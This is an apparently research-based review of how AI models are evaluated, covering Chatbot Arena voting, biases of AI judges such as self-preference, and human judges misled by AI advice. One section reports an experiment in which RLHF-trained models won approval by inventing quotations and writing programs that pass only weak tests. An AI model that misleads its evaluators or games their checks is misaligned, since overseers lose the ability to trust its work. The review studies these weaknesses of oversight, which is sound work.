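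Arena's figure is roughly what luck alone would produce. With about 4,000 votes, a score has a standard deviation of around 5 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 11 points above average (2.25 × 5). If voters really do prefer some variants to others, much of the chosen variant's gain will last. Arena considers this a benefit, since the site has helped a company find its best model. But the Maverick case suggests that the variant voters like most may not be the most useful elsewhere.

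The two sides also disagreed about how the data was divided. Companies can collect the prompts their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Arena objected to an 8.8% figure for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

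Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helps by training models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts like those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. The result is still good evidence that a company can train for this kind of test without making its model much better in general.

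### What had changed by late 2026

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 models had almost disappeared from the comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. In September 2025, the site still showed high-scoring models more often (LMArena, 2025). Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, with exceptions for new and leading models.

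The same policy addresses the Maverick problem. A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public, and Arena removes the model if the public version differs. If a company tested a model privately, the model's score stays "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after release. This should remove most of the advantage of a lucky score.

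But Arena has not adopted the proposals to publish every private result and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets companies test several variants and withdraw them, so companies can keep choosing the one that voters like best. Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with these companies. In January 2026 it was selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses at a rate of more than $30 million a year.

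According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has produced some of its newer rankings since July 2026 with AI judges trained on millions of past votes, so these rankings no longer need new votes. The judges have probably learned the voters' tastes along with their good judgement.

### Ratings depend on what people expect

People's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that users had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and the rise remained when the researchers allowed for changes in the prompts.

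The rankings were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Bradley-Terry scores are therefore fairly safe from this drift, because users judge both answers by the same standard. Satisfaction ratings, however, could fall even if a product stayed the same, and the company could wrongly conclude that the product had got worse.

In July 2026 Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested the effect of expectations directly in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 American online workers one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page first introduced the model. A third of the participants read an accurate description, another third read that they had a better model than they did, and the rest read that they had a worse one. Everyone then used the model to produce an image, a job application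 message and some humorous acronyms.

Before starting, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for an undersold one. Their ratings for usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the three tasks, the gap between the groups was smaller but remained. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, but better models produced better work.

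Morabito and colleagues also looked at why people changed their ratings. The change in a person's ratings correlated with whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence), but its correlation with the quality of the person's work was indistinguishable from zero (−0.01 and 0.11).

This contrast is probably overstated. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such noisy scores would hide part of any real link between quality and ratings. Asking whether a model met expectations is also close to asking whether someone's opinion of it has improved. Still, the experiment shows that a description can influence ratings even after people have used the model, which matters for customer surveys and for anyone who tries a model after reading about its launch.

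Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to Arena's votes, but Arena hides the models' names, so voters have no reason to expect more from one answer than from the other. Expectations could still influence votes if voters recognise a model by its style, as some of the experts in GDPval may have done.

### What voters can check

Chiang and colleagues compared Arena votes with the verdicts of two Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, though the students were not specialists in each subject. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine.

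| | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between users and each checker | 73% and 78% | 74% and 83% |
| Agreement between the two checkers | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with users | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with each checker | 89% and 87% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but much of the agreement they found comes from GPT-4 Turbo winning so often. If two people chose it at random, one 81% of the time and the other 89%, they would agree on about 75% of comparisons, slightly more than the 73% observed. With ties excluded, agreement beyond chance averages about 0.2 between users and checkers and 0.3 between the checkers.

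The users still ranked the models in the right order, but they underestimated the gap. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 by the equivalent of about 255 points, compared with about 350 for the checkers. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to users making mistakes or missing factual errors.

When two models are closer, errors that voters miss can reverse their ranking. Suppose one model is more accurate and the other is more pleasant to read. On 90% of requests both are right, and voters prefer the pleasant one 55% of the time. On the other 10% only the accurate model is right, but voters notice this only 30% of the time and otherwise choose by style as before. The pleasant model then wins 53% of the votes and leads by about 23 rating points. If voters noticed every error, the accurate model would win by a narrow margin. Collecting more votes would not correct the ranking,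 as with any bias that voters share.

Votes are therefore good evidence of what people like, and of quality where people can judge it. A user can tell whether a joke is funny, whether an explanation is clear, or whether a small program runs. When voters cannot spot an error, as with the bakery's unpaid rent, their votes are poor evidence of correctness, and training a model on such votes could make it better at hiding mistakes. In 2026 Arena added a separate measure of factual accuracy for text and search. According to Mehr News, it picks out the checkable claims in an answer and verifies them.

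## Experiments on AI models used as judges

An AI judge can check every line of an answer, which few voters have time to do, and costs far less than an expert. Researchers began to use them widely after 2023, when a study found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

### The 2023 result and its limits

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers with about 3,000 votes by 58 people. The answers came from six models responding to the 80 chat requests of MT-Bench. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

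The higher figures leave out about a third of the comparisons, those in which someone declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. These were probably the closest contests. The six models also differed widely in ability, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched models and nearly 100% of the time on the least evenly matched. As with the Arena votes on GPT-4 Turbo, high agreement is easy to reach when one model nearly always wins, but two of today's frontier models are more like the evenly matched pairs.

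The result is also weak evidence about expert work. The voters were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, and they voted for the answer they preferred. Preference is a reasonable standard for a travel blog but not for a diagnosis. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on grading maths answers, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Some of the problems were elementary, and GPT-4 could solve them when asked separately. Failures dropped to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate session and was then given its solution as a reference.

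### Order, length and irrelevant text

Researchers isolate the effect of order by showing a judge the same two answers twice and swapping them the second time. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same request, so their quality was similar. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on only 23.8%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. Renaming the two assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, so its verdicts had depended partly on the label "Assistant A".

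The usual remedy is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of comparisons and turns many close contests into ties. In a large test, random order is enough to stop the bias from helping any one model on average, though single verdicts remain unreliable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models rank randomly ordered answers to medical questions. Correcting for any remaining effect of position did not change their main result. Order therefore did not distort the averages, but current judges may still be influenced by it.

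Length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that included a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding anything, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested ranked answers that were twice as long 1.31 places higher out of eight and scored them 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale. These figures control for which model wrote the answer, so the difference isn't just due to better models writing more. In simulated consultations with patients, answers twice as long ranked up to three places higher. But nobody padded these answers, and completeness was one of the five criteria, so longer answers probably deserved some of the gain.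 Adjusting scores for length, as Arena does, can remove both deserved and undeserved credit. Padding some answers on purpose would show how much of the gain is undeserved.

Some judges also give high scores to text that doesn't answer the question. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues found this by pairing long medical answers with unrelated questions. An evaluator can guard against this by planting a few mismatched or empty answers among the real ones and rejecting any judge that passes them.

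### Does a judge favour its own work?

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether models are biased towards their own answers. A judge that prefers its own answer may be biased, or the answer may be better.

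Ansari and colleagues deal with this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked about their patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The table gives the average place of each model's answers, derived from the win rates and biases in the study.

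| Model | Place given by itself | Place given by the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also rated them highly. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of its own answers differed much more from the other judges' ratings. Sol came fourth when all eight judges were counted, but falls to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, when each judge's votes on its own answers are excluded.

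A small part of the 1.22-place bias is mechanical, because judges that move their own answers up push everyone else's down. If all eight judges behaved alike, each would only have to move its own answers up by about 1.07 places to produce it. Removing the written criteria made no real difference to the bias. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for that test. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the treatment it recommends, and hiding names does not remove the bias.

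The study does not show whether the judges were wrong. A model that rates a treatment highly will recommend it and approve of an answer that recommends it. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so Sol may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven judges were wrong.

Using questions with known answers, researchers can separate a judge's favouritism from its inability to identify the correct answer. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one for either reason. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer over the correct one just as often, it has shown no special preference for its own.

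They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Individual judges varied widely. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. On general chat requests, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points, about half the original figure. For those requests, three other AI judges decided which answers were inferior. The models were also older and mostly much smaller than those in the medical study.

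The two causes affect a ranking differently. An uncertain judge gives undeserved credit to wrong answers from every model, which makes the models harder to tell apart, whereas a judge that favours its own answers raises one model relative to the others.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 ingredients and did this 30 times. A simple program could identify the model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models then scored all 300 selections without being told which model had made each one.

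Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same score. With all ten included, the preference was 0.18 points in a simple analysis, but it was not significant in an analysis that let it vary between judges.

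Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the researchers labelled it as the judge's own than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was correct. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of the medical study, where the judges saw product names, which a model may not connect with itself.

Other recent studies have also found no self-preference. Mukherjee and colleagues tested two models that both wrote and judged answers to health questions in Indian languages, and detected no bias towards their own model families. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in five AI judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. None of the judges met the study's criterion for bias, but this is weak evidence because no expert had graded the coach's answers.

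These studies suggest that self-preference varies greatly between judges and tasks, and that older methods often exaggerated it. An evaluator can avoid most of the risk by never letting a model judge its own work. Judges may also favour other models from the same company. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured the two answers from their own family by an average of 1.27 places, but this average includes the judge's own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates the effect of family by using panels in which no judge scores its own output.

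### Tests with one correct answer

A more direct way to test a judge is to give it answers that researchers know to be right or wrong. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge compares a correct and an incorrect answer to a hard question. The same model wrote both answers, so their style offers few clues to which is correct. GPT-4o chose correctly in 56.6% of the pairs, even when it had to write its own answer first. It reached 75% in mathematics but only about 51% on knowledge questions, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o was stronger than the 2023 version of GPT-4, so this test was evidently much harder than choosing between chat answers of very different quality.

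RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Most of its questions come with four answers, only one of which is good. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first version, which used pairs of answers. The format explains some of the drop, because a judge that can identify the good answer for 60% of questions and guesses on the rest would score 80% with two options and 70% with four.

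These tests can show that a judge misses errors, but a high score is only partial evidence that the judge is reliable. The tests cover questions with definite answers, and a judge that marks equations well may still be poor at weighing a legal argument. They also become outdated quickly, since newer models can solve many questions that GPT-4o could not.

A judge's ability to grade answers to a question depends heavily on whether it can answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI judges marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Judges that seemed to agree well with people overall agreed much less on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving judges a correct reference answer written by a person remedied this. With such references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with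 references written by a model.

In Zheng and colleagues' maths test, GPT-4's own solutions worked well as references because GPT-4 could solve most of the problems. A judge that can't solve a problem will write a wrong reference and may then reject correct answers.

A judge can therefore be less accurate on harder questions than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose it correctly grades 95% of answers to questions it can solve and 55% of answers to questions it can't. It would be right 91% of the time on a test where it can solve 90% of the questions, but only 67% of the time on a frontier test where it can solve 30%.

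### Why five judges may be worth little more than one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of a single judge. This works well if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. In one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that chose among the wrong ones at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

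Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, which extends the problem of self-preference to other, similar models.

Suppose five AI judges each mark the same 100 legal memos as sound or unsound, and each marks 80 correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote marks about 94 correctly. Now suppose 15 of the memos contain a trap like the bakery's unpaid rent, which all five judges miss, and each judge also makes five independent mistakes on the other memos. The majority vote corrects nearly all of the independent mistakes but none of the 15 shared ones, so the panel marks about 85 memos correctly. Adding another hundred judges who miss the same trap would leave the total at about 85.

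The panel with shared errors would also look more trustworthy, because any two of its judges agree on about 91 of the 100 memos, compared with 68 for two independent judges.

The number of independent judges that would reduce the noise in an average score by as much as k judges whose errors have a correlation of c is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

In the second panel, the correlation between errors is about 0.71, so the five judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.71, or about 1.4.

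Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much panels help in practice, using the Indian-language answers that three people and five AI judges had rated. The correlation between an AI judge and a person was 88% as high as the correlation between two people when they rated whether the answer did what the task required, 66% when they rated whether it contained invented facts, and 58% when they rated whether its language was acceptable. The answers, judges and people were the same each time, so only the question asked can explain the difference.

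The table gives the results of averaging the AI judges' scores, converted into approximate correlations with the mean rating of two people. The last column gives the correlation for a third person, whose ratings were not part of that mean.

| Question about the answer | One AI judge | Five AI judges | Unlimited AI judges (projected) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do what the task required? | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
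| Does it contain invented facts? | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

On the first question, two AI judges were enough to match one person. On the other two, a panel of any size is projected to fall slightly short of one person. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise this shortfall, but it is small, and five AI judges are usually cheaper than one person. More importantly, most of the benefit comes from the first few judges, after which the panel settles on a view that the AI judges share but people only partly agree with.

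Mukherjee and colleagues class invented facts as a subjective matter, although in principle anyone can check a fact. The people in the study agreed no more about invented facts than about language, perhaps because checking takes effort. AI judges may therefore come close to people only on questions that are easy to check in practice.

Using models from different companies may not be enough to make a panel diverse. On a separate set of health questions, each of the three most similar pairs of judges contained models from two different companies. Training three models on human ratings made them use more of the scale but hardly changed which answers they rated higher. Showing a trained judge some answers with human ratings while it was judging helped more, though the researchers tried this with only one model.

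### Consistent judges who disagree with people

Some evaluators check a judge by asking it the same question again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 short answers three times each. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average of nine people's ratings was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Qwen's were almost 10 points too high.

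The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is very high for open answers, so noise in their ratings can't explain the gap. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and both judges were small. The result shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens with strong judges.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges on harder material. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three frontier models then rated how thoroughly the model had handled each step of the legal test, with the court's own reasoning for comparison. The AI judges agreed with each other fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41), but their scores correlated only 0.16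 to 0.33 with the students' average.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. The evidence that they are not valid is weaker than it looks, because the students' alpha was only 0.09. If we treat that as the reliability of one student's ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three. A flawless judge's scores would correlate with that average at only √0.23, or about 0.48, so the best AI judge's correlation of 0.33 would be around two thirds of the possible maximum.

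Nearly all of the students' ratings were near the top of the scale, and 87% were within one point of each other. With so little variation, their alpha could be low even if they rated carefully. Both groups ranked the three ways of instructing GPT-5.4 in the same order, so the AI judges may have been good enough to choose between sets of instructions, even if they were not good enough to score single cases.

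### Where AI judges match people closely

AI judges do much better when they only have to compare an answer with established facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. GPT-5.6 Sol was given the verified answers and judged whether each reply gave all, some or none of them without a serious error. It agreed with graduate students on 90% to 93% of the replies from four models, or 0.82 to 0.88 after correcting for chance.

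The same model ranked its own medical answers about three places higher than the other judges did. But when it judged its own replies about disputed facts, its agreement with the students was no worse than for the other models. It overstated its share of complete answers by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other three models. Because it was given the answers, self-preference could have little effect.

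In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a report on a piece of software had found a known security flaw. The judge received the official description of the flaw and the code that fixed it. Two doctoral students in security checked 50 of the findings without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48.

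Most findings in the study did not match the known flaw, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students on roughly 85% of them. After correcting for this, agreement is still about 0.8. Both times the judge was mistaken, it rejected a correct finding. Liu and Böhme also checked every finding the judge accepted in the whole study, and only one was wrong.

Having a correct reference partly explains why agreement was better in these studies, but the judges who graded answers on the human rights cases had the court's reasoning and still agreed poorly. The question also has to be narrow, like the yes/no criteria in a good rubric. Whether a reply mentions 27 August has a definite answer, and people who check it nearly always agree. Choosing between a four and a five for the thoroughness of a legal analysis requires deciding how much each omission matters, which the court's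 judgment doesn't specify.

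## Experiments on human judges who can be misled

People also judge better when they have a correct answer to compare with, but in practice they often lack one. To measure how easily a convincing answer misleads judges, researchers use questions with known answers and withhold those answers from the judges.

### Checking answers outside one's own field

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not easily reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they identified later. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent over 30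 minutes per question on average. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

If the outsiders guessed whenever they did not know, their score of 34% means they worked out only about 12% of the answers (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34). On the same assumption, the specialists, who scored 65%, worked out about 53%. Half an hour with a search engine was therefore a poor substitute for training in the field. The questions were written to be hard to look up, so outsiders would probably do better on ordinary ones. The results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, are even less typical, because it includes only questions that most of the outsiders got wrong.

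GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out. Leading models now score higher than the specialists, so most people who ask such questions could not check a reply by working out the answer themselves. GPQA does not test whether they could judge a reply that comes with an explanation. An explanation gives them something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Training a model to win approval

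Companies often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the model learns to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If the raters miss errors, this training could make the model better at hiding them, as with user votes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long stories and articles by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer about a text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on tests they wrote. No judge knew whether an answer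 came from a model before or after RLHF training.

Approval rose in all three experiments, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the predicted rating | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
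| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The judges' error rate on the reading task was 59%, so they would have done better to ignore the model's argument and toss a coin, which would give an error rate of 50%. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they had not become careless. After training, the model was better at inventing quotations and statistics, and it contradicted itself less often.

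Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

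The experiment was a hard test for the judges. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read. The judges had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's account. The two models were also very small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found more serious problems when they tried to build on the work. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the training code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The program that predicted ratings was never given the texts. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

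The replication restored the full texts, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Training with the rating program based on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the researchers shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text. The original paper's first author told the researchers that the missing information reflected the limits of real human judges, but the paper does not mention it.

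Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the other reading experiment, so the evidence that people accepted more wrong answers after the training still stands. But their results undermine the claim that ordinary training produces such answers. The risk is probably greatest when a model cannot do a task well but can still earn approval for it, which may also be true of the hardest work that companies give to much stronger models.

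### Can experts resist bad advice?

Experts can check an answer against more knowledge, but they can also be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

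The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience therefore reduced the effect of wrong suggestions a good deal, but did not eliminate it. The wrong suggestions came without elaborate explanations, so experts can be misled without persuasive writing. The review found no study that directly tested whether the fluent language of newer models makes the problem worse.

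Learning about AI does not fully protect doctors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the cases with errors by about 23 percentage points.

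A model's stated confidence can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions and then saw a model's answer and its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their confidence rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%, so the gap between the two grew from about 6 points to about 15.

Length has a less consistent effect. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A short answer raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either gain could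 have been due to chance.

When GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% for those who saw a step-by-step explanation. Length cannot explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189. Each diagnosis in a list came with a short justification, which may have made the wrong one at the top seem well considered, even though a list looks more cautious.

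The step-by-step explanations helped partly because their advice was more often correct. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its reasoning, compared with 65% for the first diagnosis on its lists. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared. However, this also removed many of the cases in which the form of the advice could have mattered.

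Experts do not always act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings about as often after seeing an error (21%) as after seeing a correct rating (17%). Because they usually kept their own ratings, wrong AI ratings did little harm when the experts had already rated the video correctly, but correct AI ratings also had little chance to help them.

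### Two models arguing before a judge

If one adviser misleads a judge, a second might expose the mistake. In AI safety research, "debate" is a method in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that a false argument is harder to defend than to attack. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

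In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and weaker AI models on 10 unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

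The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate result is encouraging, but judging from the percentages, the group had only 92 people, so the 95% confidence interval around the final score runs from about 47% to 68%. Because many judges began with the wrong belief, they may still have been little better than guessing after the debate.

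Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. In a larger group that included people who went on to discuss the debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When several judges voted, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could have been chance.

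In real use, judges usually know which answer the model itself prefers, but in the debate experiment they did not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, and let them question it about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly.

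People were right 55% of the time before the conversation. Those who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its direct answer. Those who first read its arguments for both options reached 73%. The difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, but people who read both arguments did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong. They were also less willing to move towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

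### More time and access to the web

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave judges much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same subjects, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

The freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. In the first of the study's two rounds, the list significantly lowered scores (72% compared with 74%). In the second round, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, it made no detectable difference. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the points on the lists would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have helped.

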